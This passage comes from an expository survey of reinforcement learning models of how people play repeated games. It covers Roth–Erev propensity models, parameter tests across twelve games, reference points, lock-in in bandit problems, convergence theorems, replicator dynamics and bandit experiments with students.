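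A more serious difficulty is how responders change with experience. In the propensity model, a responder who occasionally accepts a small offer becomes slightly more willing to accept one again, while a rejection earns nothing and so does not strengthen the tendency to reject. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers and found that experienced responders accepted high offers more often but low offers less often. Responders were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. These patterns fitted models of reciprocity, in which people repay kind or unkind treatment, better than models of adaptive learning. Roth and Erev's reply does not address this evidence, which concerns how behaviour changes after the first rounds. Responders' slow learning may still help to explain why proposers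 stay near an equal split, but the model seems to predict that responders will become more willing to accept low offers, when in fact they become less willing.

The learning rule does better in a test that Duffy describes from his own work with Nick Feltovich. Duffy and Feltovich let simulated players learn from others' payoffs as well as their own, by adding half of the payoff they saw another player earn to the propensity for that player's strategy. They simulated the best-shot and ultimatum games before running the experiments with people, and the simulations predicted the effect of observing others very well. Predicting the effect of a change in an experiment's rules is harder than reproducing data already collected.

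### Predicting the intermediate term

Most theoretical work on learning in games had focused on where a process ends up as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Roth and Erev argued that behavior in the period well before that limit can matter more. They called this period the intermediate term and said it begins roughly when the learning curve flattens. In their simulations it began after some tens of rounds, and in the ultimatum game it lasted for thousands or even hundreds of thousands of rounds.

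Roth and Erev had first run the ultimatum game with random initial propensities, for up to a million rounds. The versions of the model produced similar results until about round 10,000 and then diverged. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand in the cutoff version ranged from 2 to 9 across simulations, and it was 9 in only 5 of 100. One pair of players settled permanently on a demand of 7 after 26,865 rounds, although the responder would have accepted 8. In the version with experimentation and forgetting, the most common demand after 100,000 rounds was 8 in 80 simulations and 9 in 12. Roth and Erev continued five simulations of this version to a million rounds, and all five reached the perfect equilibrium.

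The forgetting and cutoff versions make almost the same predictions for people who play ten or a hundred rounds, even though only the forgetting version supports perfect equilibrium in the limit. Convergence theorems describe that limit, but in the ultimatum game the speed of learning matters more.

Roth and Erev thought that this applied outside the laboratory too, writing that "we live and die in the intermediate term". None of the annual labour markets Roth had studied had gone more than fifty years, or fifty rounds, without changing enough to become a different game.

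They also had less confidence in the models' long-run predictions. A weak influence that a model leaves out will hardly show while people are learning quickly, but it may determine where behaviour goes next once learning has almost stopped. Roth and Erev compared this to a coastline. Erosion might eventually turn every shore into a sandy beach, but where the rock wears away slowly, a volcanic eruption or a build-up of sediment may reshape the coast first.

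If the versions make nearly the same predictions for ten rounds, Roth and Erev's ten-round results cannot show whether μ, ε or f belongs in the model. Roth and Erev accepted this. They also suspected that people's actual learning rules differed in important ways from theirs, and that many such rules would lead quickly to equilibrium in the market and best-shot games but not in the ultimatum game. If they were right, the simulations are better evidence about the games than about how people learn. Testing the rule itself required longer experiments and parameters fixed across many games, which Erev and Roth took up in 1998.

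## Predicting play with fixed parameters, and the need for a reference point

In their earlier work, Roth and Erev had started their simulated bargainers from data on the same people whose later choices they wanted to reproduce. Erev and Roth later took on the harder task of finding a single set of parameter values that would work across many games. To avoid favouring games that suited their model, they used every experiment they could find in which people played a game with a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies for at least 100 rounds, and added one of their own.

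This gave them twelve games. Four came from a 1960 book by Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson, whose participants played about 200 rounds for no money. The fifth was the new experiment, in which ten pairs played one of these four games for 500 rounds and earned 0.1 shekel for each win. The other seven were a two-action game from Malcolm and Lieberman, a four-action game from O'Neill, two versions of a five-action game from Rapoport and Boebel, and the three matching-pennies games from Ochs's *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria* (1995).

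### The models and their scores

In the one-parameter model, all of a player's initial propensities are equal and only their sum, S(1), is adjustable. The three-parameter model adds experimentation (ε) and forgetting (f).

*On Learning To Become a Successful Loser* (Bereby-Meyer and Erev, 1998) gives the three parameter values that best fitted the twelve games: ε = 0.2, f = 0.1 and an S(1) of nine times the average payoff from choosing at random. Forgetting is a hundred times faster than in the 1995 bargaining simulations, which almost removes the slowdown in learning built into the basic model. In this version, a player forgets a tenth of the old total and then adds the new payoff, so the total starts at nine average payoffs and levels off at ten (p/f, where p is the average payoff). If we ignore experimentation, an average payoff therefore closes about a tenth of the gap between the chosen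 action's probability and certainty, both at the start and hundreds of rounds later.

Erev and Roth tested the models in two ways. They chose the one set of parameter values that best fit all twelve games together, and they also tested prediction by estimating the values on eleven games and using them to simulate the twelfth. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in a paper also called *Predicting How People Play Games*, reprint the best-fit scores for each game. The table gives the mean squared deviation multiplied by 100, so 1.00 means a typical error of ten percentage points. In probabilistic fictitious play, players usually choose the best response to the opponent's past play.

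| | One-parameter model | Three-parameter model | Probabilistic fictitious play (four parameters) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes–Atkinson design (average of 5) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 7.02 |
| Malcolm and Lieberman | 2.27 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 2.11 |
| O'Neill | 1.81 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Rapoport and Boebel (average of 2) | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Ochs, x = 9 | 2.71 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.24 |
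| Ochs, x = 4 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| Ochs, x = 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| All 12 games | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 3.57 |

The three-parameter model fits better than probabilistic fictitious play in ten of the twelve games with one fewer parameter, though the difference in typical error is less than one percentage point. For prediction, as opposed to fit, Erev and Roth concluded that adding forgetting and experimentation improves on the one-parameter model, and that fictitious play does too. The one-parameter model's score is only slightly worse for prediction than for fit, at 1.02 compared with 1.00.

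Erev and Roth also concluded that even the one-parameter model "robustly outperforms" equilibrium. It does on average over all twelve games, but only because of the five with the Suppes–Atkinson design. On the other seven, equilibrium averages 1.12 and the one-parameter model 1.50 (lower is better), and equilibrium does better in six of them. The three-parameter model averages 0.86 on these seven games, which is still better than equilibrium.

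The payoffs help explain why equilibrium predicts play so badly in the Suppes–Atkinson games. If both players start by choosing at random in the game that Erev and Roth repeated, Player 1 wins 55 per cent of the time with A and 25 per cent with B, and so learns to choose A. In equilibrium, however, Player 1 should choose A only three times in eight. B is better for Player 1 only when Player 2 chooses A more than seven times in eight, and Player 2 starts with a much weaker incentive to choose A, which wins 65 per cent of the time compared with 55 per cent for B. Paying people made little difference, since equilibrium scored 6.12 in the paid version and more than 7 in the two unpaid ones.

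### Ochs's matching pennies

Learning also starts by moving play away from equilibrium in Ochs's games. Let x be Player 1's prize if both players pick A. When x is 9 and both players choose at random, Player 1 earns an average of 4.5 from A and only 0.5 from B.

In this example, each player's initial propensities add up to nine times the player's average payoff from random play, and there is no forgetting or experimentation. The average payoff is 2.5 for Player 1 and 0.5 for Player 2, so the totals are 22.5 and 4.5. One success with A raises Player 1's probability of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.64, but one success with B raises the probability of B only to 0.52. As Player 1 chooses A more often, Player 2 wins more with B and learns to choose it. But A still pays Player 1 more on average until Player 2's probability of A falls below 0.1. The model therefore predicts a long period in which Player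 1 chooses A more than half the time, although the equilibrium probability is one half whatever the prize.

The equilibrium prediction gets worse as the prize grows. Its typical error is about 7 percentage points when x is 1, 12 when x is 4 and 15 when x is 9. The one-parameter model does slightly worse than equilibrium in all three games, so explaining why people depart from equilibrium is not enough to predict how far they depart from it. The three-parameter model cuts the error at x = 9 to about 12 points. Forgetting probably helps because Player 1's early successes with A lose weight once Player 2 has adapted.

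Ochs's games are an unusual test of learning because players made their choices in sets of ten plays. Before each set, they announced how many times they would choose A, and they saw results only after the set ended. A game of 560 or 640 plays therefore contained only 56 or 64 decisions.

### A rival without random choice

Sarin and Vahid explained the same data without any randomness in how people choose. In their model, a player assesses what each action will pay and always picks the action with the highest assessment. After each round, the assessment of the chosen action moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the payoff received, and the other assessments stay the same.

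The best single value for that fraction was 0.01. If a player assesses A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and A then pays nothing every time, the player will choose A for 19 rounds before switching to B. Each simulated player is predictable, but the players' initial assessments are drawn at random between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, so a group of them can look as if it is mixing.

Sarin and Vahid's model had a best-fit score of 0.92, against 1.00 for Erev and Roth's one-parameter model (lower is better), but the two predicted almost equally well, at 1.01 and 1.02. The three-parameter model still fitted much better, at 0.59. These scores are averages over blocks of rounds, and dividing the rounds differently can change which model scores better, so Sarin and Vahid also compared simulated and actual choices round by round in two of the games. In the paid Suppes–Atkinson game, a statistical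 test rejected each learning model in about 50 of the 500 rounds, while it rejected equilibrium in 153 rounds for Player 1 and 219 for Player 2. In O'Neill's game, equilibrium did better than the learning models, with 9 rejections for Player 1 in 105 rounds against about 30 for each of them.

The assessment model does much better, improving to 0.43, when its parameter can differ between games. But the best value then ranges from 0.004 in two of the Suppes–Atkinson games to 0.979 in O'Neill's game, where players would remember almost nothing about an action except its latest payoff. The value of 0.01 is therefore a compromise between very different games, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of how fast people learn. Sarin and Vahid's result is stronger evidence that we cannot tell from average choice frequencies whether individuals choose at random.

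### Games drawn at random

Equilibrium predicted much worse in some experimenters' games than in others', so the choice of games could determine which model predicted best. Using every published experiment removes one kind of selection, but the original experimenters had chosen their games for their own reasons. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, therefore generated games at random. Every game had two players with two actions each, and one player won each round. For each of the four combinations of actions, they drew Player 1's probability of winning at random from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and they kept the games that had a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies. Because these games are a random sample, a model's average error on them estimates its average error over the whole class.

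Each person played one game for 500 rounds against one anonymous opponent, knew the probabilities and earned 4 cents for each win. Data from 30 games, each played by one pair, were used to set the models' parameters. The models then predicted play in ten further games, each played by nine pairs in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh.

One cannot judge whether a model is good enough to use from its mean squared error alone. Erev and colleagues compared each model with the practical alternative of watching other people play the game and predicting that the next pair will behave as those people did on average. A model's equivalent number of observations is the number of pairs one would have to watch to predict as accurately as the model does.

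The formula follows from two sources of error. Let S² be the variance between people who play the same game in the same role. Even someone who knew the true average would miss a new player's behaviour by S², in squared terms. Someone who estimates the average from m other players adds an error of S²/m. If the model's mean squared error is M, its own added error is M − S². The two methods are equally accurate when S²/m = M − S², which gives

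equivalent number of observations = S²/(M − S²)

For the first 100 rounds, S² was 0.03204. Equilibrium had an error of 0.0750, so its equivalent number is 0.03204/(0.0750 − 0.03204), or about 0.7, which means it was less informative than watching a single pair. The reinforcement model had an error of 0.0329, so its equivalent number is about 37 pairs.

| Equivalent number of observations | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
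|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, normalised | 14.0 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Fictitious play, normalised | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |

The normalised versions make players less sensitive to payoff differences when payoffs vary a lot. All five learning models in the table use the logit rule, and the reinforcement models average payoffs instead of adding them up, so the comparison is not a direct test of the 1998 propensity model. Erev and colleagues report similar findings for the 1998 model and for Sarin and Vahid's model.

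The high values are less precise than they look, because the formula divides by a very small number when a model's error is close to S². Normalised fictitious play had an error of 0.0387 in the last 100 rounds, which gave an equivalent number of 107. An error of 0.0397 would have given about 28. We can therefore be much more confident in the gap between equilibrium and the learning models than in any ranking of the learning models. A high value can also reflect large differences between people, because these make each observed pair less useful for predicting the next.

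The study also shows that extra parameters can make predictions worse. The experience-weighted attraction model, which has five parameters, fitted the 30 games best but was one of the two weakest learning models at predicting the other ten games over all 500 rounds. Reinforcement learning, which has two parameters, predicted better even though it uses the payoff table only to set the initial propensities and does not use the opponent's choices.

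The same measure gives a rule for combining a model with data. If a model is worth k pairs and someone has observed m pairs, the model's prediction should get a weight of about k/(k + m). For predictions over all 500 rounds, reinforcement learning would still get 60 per cent of the weight after nine pairs, and equilibrium 8 per cent.

### Predicting the effect of watching others

In *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, Duffy and Feltovich compared two versions of the ultimatum and best-shot games. In one, people saw only their own results, and in the other, they also saw what one randomly chosen pair had just done and earned.

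In the simulations they ran beforehand with Roth and Erev's basic model, an observed payoff counted half as much as an earned one. A proposer whose demand of 5 succeeds, and who sees another proposer's demand of 6 succeed, adds 5 to the propensity for demanding 5 and 3 to the propensity for demanding 6. Responders' choices are harder to learn from, because accepting a demand of 6 does not show whether the responder would also have accepted 7. The model therefore divides the observed payoff among all the strategies that could explain the choice.

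Duffy and Feltovich took the initial propensities from first-round play in earlier experiments and ran 100 simulations of each version. In the simulations, observing other players made ultimatum proposers demand less, moving them further from the perfect equilibrium, but made first movers in the best-shot game provide less, moving them closer to it. In both games, observation reinforced the actions that already earned high payoffs. The ultimatum forecast is more striking because one might expect extra information to help people find the equilibrium.

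The experiment confirmed the forecast for the ultimatum game. In the best-shot game, the difference was in the predicted direction but small and not statistically significant. Duffy's later survey describes the predictions as very good, but the original paper more fairly calls the results mixed.

### Why the lowest payoff is a poor zero point

Erev and Roth's one-parameter and three-parameter models, like the 1995 model, subtract the lowest possible payoff from every payoff. The worst outcome therefore adds nothing to an action's propensity and every other outcome adds something, so no result can count against an action. If an experimenter adds the same amount to every payoff, the lowest payoff rises by that amount too, and the models' predictions stay the same.

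Bereby-Meyer and Erev tested this prediction with 42 students in Haifa. In each of 500 rounds, a student guessed which of two colours would appear. One colour appeared 70 per cent of the time, so the best policy was always to guess it. In one group, a correct guess earned 4 points and a wrong one 0. In the second group the payoffs were 2 and −2, and in the third they were 0 and −4. Students in the groups with losses began with more points, so any given pattern of guesses led to the same expected total in every group.

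The students who could not lose points learned more slowly. Those who faced payoffs of 4 and 0 chose the common colour significantly less often than those who faced 2 and −2 or 0 and −4, and the two groups with losses did not differ significantly. With the parameter values that best fitted the twelve games, the three-parameter model missed the students' choices by about 16 percentage points. Estimating new values from the students' data reduced the error to about 5 percentage points, but the model cannot predict a difference between the groups with any values.

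Erev and colleagues also found the effect in a game. In *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, 28 pairs played the Suppes–Atkinson game described above, with payoffs of either 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or 0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss. People chose the action that had earned more on average so far 68 per cent of the time when a loss paid −0.5, and 63 per cent when it paid 0. Faster learning initially moved Player 1 further from equilibrium, as one would expect from the payoffs.

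### The adjustable reference point

Erev and Roth had already proposed a remedy in a 1996 manuscript. Their adjustable reference point model measures each payoff x against a reference point ρ, which changes with experience. The reinforcement is

R = x − ρ(t)

and can be negative. The reference point starts at zero. After each round it moves 1 per cent of the way towards the payoff if the payoff was at least as high as the reference point, and 2 per cent if it was lower, so disappointments lower expectations faster than successes raise them. A tiny minimum value stops any propensity from reaching zero.

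The colour task shows why this makes a difference. The table gives the average reinforcement from each guess at the start, leaving out experimentation.

| Payoffs for a correct and a wrong guess | Common colour, measured from the lowest payoff | Rare colour, measured from the lowest payoff | Common colour, measured from zero | Rare colour, measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
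| 2 and −2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0 and −4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −2.8 |

With payoffs of 4 and 0, both propensities grow and guesses of the rare colour keep earning reinforcement, so the ratio between the propensities changes slowly. With 2 and −2, one propensity grows while the other shrinks, so the common colour soon dominates. With 0 and −4, both shrink at first, but the reference point also falls, and a correct guess that pays 0 then counts as a gain. By then the propensities are small, so even a small gain changes the probabilities a lot.

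In the 4-and-0 group, the reference point eventually rises far enough for a wrong guess to count as a loss. If someone guesses the common colour 70 per cent of the time, and so is right 58 per cent of the time, the reference point drifts towards about 1.6 and takes some 50 rounds to get halfway there. By then the early gains have raised both propensities, so each new result has less effect.

Bereby-Meyer and Erev found that this model, with parameter values from the 1996 manuscript, predicted the order of the groups and missed their choices by only about 4 percentage points. None of the six other models they tried did as well, even with parameters fitted to the students' data. Raising or lowering each parameter by half did not change this model's prediction that the 4-and-0 group would learn most slowly.

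### Payoffs far from zero

Because the reference point adjusts slowly, the simulated player learns slowly when all the payoffs are far from zero. Suppose a correct guess paid 104 and a wrong one 100. Even if the same colour appeared every time, the model would treat both payoffs as large gains for more than 100 rounds, and the simulated player would still be guessing almost at random after 500.

Erev and colleagues tried a milder version with 28 students, paying 6 and 2 in one group and −2 and −6 in the other. The model predicted that the groups would learn at very different speeds, but both learned about as slowly as the earlier 4-and-0 group. Lowering both payoffs by 2, from 4 and 0 to 2 and −2, had clearly changed the speed of learning, but the difference of 8 between these two groups had almost no effect.

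One possible explanation was that people's reference point starts at zero only if zero is a possible payoff, and otherwise starts at the worst payoff. To test this, Erev and colleagues added 50 rounds that paid zero whatever the student guessed. The two groups still learned at the same speed. The result was the same in a further experiment, where students were told nothing about guessing colours and saw only their earnings from pressing one of two keys. The range of payoffs therefore does not explain where the reference point starts.

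New parameter values did not solve the problem either, because the model needed slow forgetting and a slowly adjusting reference point to reproduce the difference near zero, but needed both to be faster to remove the difference further away. Erev and colleagues therefore proposed two alternative changes. One speeds up both processes when recent reinforcements are large relative to their variability. The other drops the moving reference point, averages payoffs, reduces payoff sensitivity when payoffs vary more, and adds a strategy of choosing whichever action has led to losses less often.

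Erev and colleagues estimated both repaired models on the colour-guessing tasks alone and then predicted Erev and Roth's twelve games. The version with the faster reference point scored 0.71, the same as probabilistic fictitious play with parameters fitted to those games. The version with the loss-avoiding strategy did worse, at 0.95, although it had described the guessing tasks better. Parameters estimated from individual choices can therefore carry over to games. But Erev and colleagues built both models after seeing the results the models had to explain, and the two make different assumptions about why losses matter. The experiments rule out the lowest payoff as a general zero point, but they don't establish what people use instead.

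## Exploiting what has worked versus experimenting

Every payoff in a repeated task is also information. If people keep repeating the action that has paid best so far (exploiting), they earn well now but learn little about the alternatives. Trying another action (experimenting) may reduce their earnings now but help them choose better later.

The two-armed bandit is the simplest form of this dilemma, because the only way to learn about an arm is to choose it. Hudja and Woods, in *Strategies in the Multi-Armed Bandit*, trace the problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on finding the better of two medical treatments. A doctor who always gives the treatment with the better record so far may never discover that the other works better.

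Suppose a gambler knows from long experience that arm A has a 60 per cent chance of paying 1 in each round. The gambler has never tried arm B, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B pays 0.5 on average, so with one round left the gambler should choose A. With more rounds left, trying B can be worthwhile because the gambler can keep choosing it if it does well and return to A if it does badly. With three rounds left, choosing A every time earns 1.8 on average, while starting with B and then choosing as well as possible earns 1.78. With four rounds left, the figures are 2.4 and 2.43, so the gambler should try B.

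The calculation becomes much harder when both arms are uncertain. The statistician John Gittins simplified it for tasks that have a fixed chance of ending after each round. The player calculates an index for each arm from that arm's record alone and always chooses the arm with the highest index. If two arms have the same expected payoff, the one with fewer trials has the higher index because there is more to learn about it.

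### Experimenting by accident

Arthur's agents and Roth and Erev's simulated players experiment because they choose at random, without calculating the value of what they might learn. An arm with a fifth of the total strength has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, whether or not the agent has anything left to learn about it.

Slow learning prolongs this accidental experimentation, because with a large C or S(1) the player tries both arms many times before either dominates. The experimentation parameter ε helps maintain the probability of unchosen actions. Forgetting keeps the total propensity low, so a success with a neglected action can still change behaviour quickly, but it also reduces the propensity of any action the player has stopped choosing.

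Sarin and Vahid's players always pick the action they assess most highly, so they experiment only when poor payoffs have lowered their assessment of one action below that of the other. If their initial assessment of the better action is too low, they may never try it.

### How a fixed total produces lock-in

Arthur's calibrated agents rescale their strengths to the same total, C, after every round. Suppose an agent keeps choosing A, which pays x every time. Each payoff raises the total to C + x, and the agent then multiplies both strengths by C/(C + x). B's strength has gained nothing, so B's probability shrinks by that factor. If B's probability was q at the start, it is qr^n after n payoffs from A, where r = C/(C + x). The chance that the agent never chooses B is therefore

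(1 − q)(1 − qr)(1 − qr²)(1 − qr³)…

A product like this stays above zero if the amounts subtracted from 1 have a finite sum. Here they form a geometric series with the finite sum q/(1 − r), so there is a positive chance that the agent never tries B. With C = 20, x = 5 and equal starting strengths, r is 0.8 and the chance is about 5 per cent. It would be 29 per cent with C = 5, and about one in 25 billion with C = 200. B's payoff does not affect this chance, because an agent that never chooses B cannot find out what it pays.

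Roth and Erev's basic model doesn't rescale the propensities. If B's propensity is b and the total starts at S, then B's probability after n payoffs of x from A is b/(S + nx), which falls only roughly in proportion to 1/n. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the probability of never trying B falls to zero. The table compares the two models when both actions start at 10 and A pays 5 each time.

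| Rounds played | Chance of not having tried B, total fixed at 20 | Chance of not having tried B, total grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.0006% |

A player who is certain to try B eventually can still go so long without trying it that nobody could distinguish them from a player who had locked in. If both propensities start at 1 instead of 10, the chance that the player has not tried B is still 12 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 3 per cent after a million.

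Real arms do not pay every time. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, analysed the case in which each arm either succeeds or fails, and a success closes a fraction θ of the gap between the chosen arm's probability and 1. With a constant θ, the agent always settles on one arm in the end. The chance that it is the better arm is higher than that arm's initial probability, but it is less than 1. If p is the better arm's initial probability and s is the worse arm's success rate, the chance of ending on the worse arm is at least

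(1 − p)^(1/(sθ))

For p = 0.5, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, this bound is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000, however good the better arm is. The true chance is higher, because the bound covers only agents who never try the better arm, and others can abandon it after a few bad results. Lamberton and colleagues also proved that the chance of ending on the worse arm approaches zero as θ does, but an agent with a very small θ learns very slowly.

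### Which rules can lock in

The same test works for other rules. If a player keeps choosing an arm that pays x every time, the probability of choosing the neglected arm falls. Lock-in is possible if this probability falls fast enough for its sum over all rounds to be finite.

| Choice rule | What happens to the numbers | Probability of the neglected arm after n rounds | Can the player lock in? |
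|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Rescaled to a fixed total C | Falls geometrically | Yes |
| Proportional | Rescaled to C × t^ν, with ν between 0 and 1 | Falls faster than any power of n | Yes |
| Proportional | Rescaled to C × t | Falls like n^(−x/C) | Only if x is greater than C |
| Proportional | Running totals | Falls like 1/n | No |
| Proportional | Running totals with forgetting | Falls geometrically | Yes |
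| Proportional | Running totals with forgetting and ε, two actions | Levels off near ε | No |
| Logit | Running totals of earned payoffs | Falls geometrically | Yes |
| Logit | Averages of earned payoffs | Levels off above zero | No |

The third row explains a result from earlier work by Posch, which *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) cites. Two players each choose between an action that always pays 2 and one that always pays 1. If their total strengths grow as C × t with C below 1, there is a positive chance that they settle on an outcome in which at least one of them always chooses the action that pays 1. Posch also proved that in two-player games with two actions each, this kind of failure is impossible when C exceeds every payoff.

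The logit rule can lock a player into one choice almost at once when it uses running totals. With λ = 1, payoffs of 5 and equal starting totals, the player never switches from the first choice more than 99 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, this falls to about 27 per cent. Using averages avoids the problem because the difference between two averages stops growing, but the player then never stops choosing the worse arm. If the averages differ by 2 and λ is 1, the worse arm still gets 12 per cent of the choices after a thousand rounds.

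Choosing in proportion to running payoff totals is between these extremes. The neglected arm's probability falls slowly enough that the player is certain to return to it, but the probability can still fall to zero in the long run if the arm is worse. Roth and Erev chose the rule for its learning curve, so this benefit was a side effect.

### What the convergence theorems prove

The calculation above shows only that a player will try the neglected arm again. A player could still return to it endlessly, get unlucky each time and drift away from it again. Proving that this does not happen was surprisingly hard.

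Mathematicians usually study such a process by treating its average movement as a smooth path. In a bandit task, the average movement is always towards the better arm. The agent could also rest at the point where it always chooses the worse arm, but any small disturbance would move it away. A standard theorem by Robin Pemantle rules out convergence to an unstable resting point as long as chance keeps pushing the process in every direction there. But an agent who always chooses the same arm makes no random choices, so the disturbances die out at that point and the theorem does not apply.

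Hopkins and Posch found this gap in the proof in Arthur's *On designing economic agents that behave like human agents*. Beggs, in a 2002 draft of *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (2005), had already noticed a different gap in Rustichini's *Optimal properties of stimulus-response learning models* (2000). Rustichini's paper states that reinforcement learning finds the best option in individual decision problems. Its proof used a theorem about processes whose average movement leads to the same point from every start. The theorem does not apply because an agent who starts with zero probability of choosing the best option can never move towards it. Hopkins and Posch stress that the earlier conclusions were essentially correct and that only the proofs failed.

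Their own theorem covers the basic Roth–Erev model, which uses the proportional rule and running totals, without ε, forgetting or a cutoff. It assumes that all payoffs are positive and bounded, and that every action starts with a positive propensity. Under these conditions, the players' choice probabilities have zero chance of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, or to an equilibrium from which small departures tend to grow. Someone facing a bandit alone therefore has zero chance of settling on an inferior arm.

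Beggs had already dealt with the individual case and also showed that if all players in a game use the basic rule, they stop playing dominated strategies (those that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does), then any that become dominated once those are gone, and so on. In two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same amount, each player's average payoff approaches their equilibrium payoff. Strategies also converge in these games if there is a unique equilibrium and either players don't randomize in it or each player has only two actions.

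These theorems leave out some simple games. Of Ochs's three matching-pennies games, only the one with a prize of 1 has payoffs that always add up to the same amount. Hopkins and Posch could not extend Beggs's result to games like the other two, even though rescaling each player's payoffs turns them into games of the kind Beggs covered. Ruling out bad resting points also doesn't prove that play comes to rest. Hopkins and Posch did prove that it comes to rest in partnership games, in which the players' interests coincide after payoffs are suitably rescaled. Play in these games almost always converges to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

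Statisticians reached a similar result while studying how to assign treatments in clinical trials. Durham and colleagues proposed a scheme in 1998 in which a doctor draws a ball from an urn to decide which treatment a patient gets, puts it back, and adds another of the same type if the treatment succeeds. This is the basic Roth–Erev model with payoffs of 1 and 0. Durham and colleagues proved that in the limit only the treatment with the highest success rate remains in use.

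Players who see what every action would have paid can learn about an action without choosing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* gives conditions under which play under Roth–Erev learning with this information converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. One condition is that players register the forgone payoffs without distortion.

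All these results concern infinitely many rounds, and none described here puts a bound on how long learning takes. They are a good reason to prefer running totals to a fixed total when modeling a very long process, but they are not evidence of which rule describes people in a laboratory session.

### The link to replicator dynamics

The smooth path used in these proofs comes from biology. Suppose p is the probability of choosing A, and A and B pay u_A and u_B on average. When payoffs are small relative to C, Arthur's calibrated agents change p in one round by an average of about

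(1/C) × p(1 − p)(u_A − u_B)

The average payoff over both actions is ū = pu_A + (1 − p)u_B, so (1 − p)(u_A − u_B) is the same as u_A − ū. Apart from the factor 1/C, which only sets the speed, the formula becomes

dp/dt = p(u_A − ū)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. They use p for the share of a population that belongs to type A, and a type spreads when it reproduces more successfully than average. In the learning model, an action becomes more likely when its payoff is higher than the player's average.

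Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that when players in a game use a version of the Bush–Mosteller rule, their choice probabilities follow the replicator path as the learning steps become smaller and more frequent. Evolutionary game theory can therefore describe how individuals learn, as well as how populations change through reproduction and death.

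The equation needs a small correction for Roth and Erev's players. Their totals grow by what they earn, so a player who earns more takes smaller steps. The corrected equation, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced, divides the right-hand side by the player's average payoff. The correction does not move the resting points. It can change which resting points are unstable when there are three or more players, but not when there are two.

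The replicator path leads to the better arm from any starting point that gives that arm some chance. Real learning steps are finite, however, and Börgers and Sarin also found that with a constant step size, play can settle on an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three step-by-step models that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink, and found that they can behave very differently with finite steps, even in games with two players and two actions each. The equation therefore describes slow learners reliably but fast learners poorly, and fast learners are also the most likely to lock in to the worse arm.

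### When a payoff of zero teaches nothing

Experimentation in the Roth–Erev model has an effect only when the player earns a positive payoff. In the version that Duffy sets out, a payoff of x adds (1 − ε)x to the propensity of the chosen action and splits εx equally among the other N − 1 actions. If x is zero, no propensity increases. Forgetting shrinks them all by the same proportion, so the choice probabilities stay the same however often the action fails. Because Erev and Roth subtract the lowest possible payoff from every payoff, x is zero whenever a player gets the worst result.

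A player who has rarely failed may hardly notice the difference, but a trader whose price is too high for any buyer earns nothing round after round. If that price has a probability of 0.9, it keeps that probability until the trader happens to choose a different price and makes a sale. Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion met this problem when they used Roth–Erev learning in a simulated wholesale electricity market in 2001. They changed the formula so that an unchosen action gains in proportion to its own propensity, whatever the player has just earned:

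chosen action: q_k(t + 1) = (1 − f)q_k(t) + (1 − ε)x

every other action: q_j(t + 1) = (1 − f)q_j(t) + q_j(t) × ε/(N − 1)

Suppose a player has two actions with propensities of 9 and 1, and that f = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. If the player chooses the first action and earns nothing, the propensities become 8.1 and 1.1, and the first action's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88. After ten such failures in a row, the probability is about 0.55, whereas under the original formula it would still be 0.90.

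The repair creates a difficulty when there are many actions. In each round, an unchosen propensity is multiplied by 1 − f + ε/(N − 1). With the values above, it grows by 10 per cent if there are two actions but shrinks by about 3 per cent if there are four. If one of the four keeps paying, the propensities of the other three shrink geometrically, so the player can lock into that action. The original formula prevents this by giving unchosen actions a share of every payoff. A modeller who adopts the repair has to check that ε/(N − 1) is at least as large as f.

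### How people explore

Hudja and Woods compared people's choices in bandit tasks with the best possible play. In 2021 they recruited 215 American college students online. Each faced 30 separate bandit problems, choosing between two or three boxes of red and blue tickets. A computer set the share of red tickets in each box at random, with every share equally likely, and a red ticket paid 50 cents. In some groups each problem lasted 25 rounds, and in others it had a 4 per cent chance of ending after each round, which also gives 25 rounds on average. The ranges in the table cover both versions.

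| | Best possible play, two boxes | Students, two boxes | Best possible play, three boxes | Students, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a box with a lower expected payoff for that round | 3% | 18–19% | 6% | 25–30% |
| Switched from the previous box | 11–13% | 12–15% | 13–14% | 17–20% |
| Chose the box with the most red tickets | 80–82% | 70–73% | 69–72% | 59–63% |

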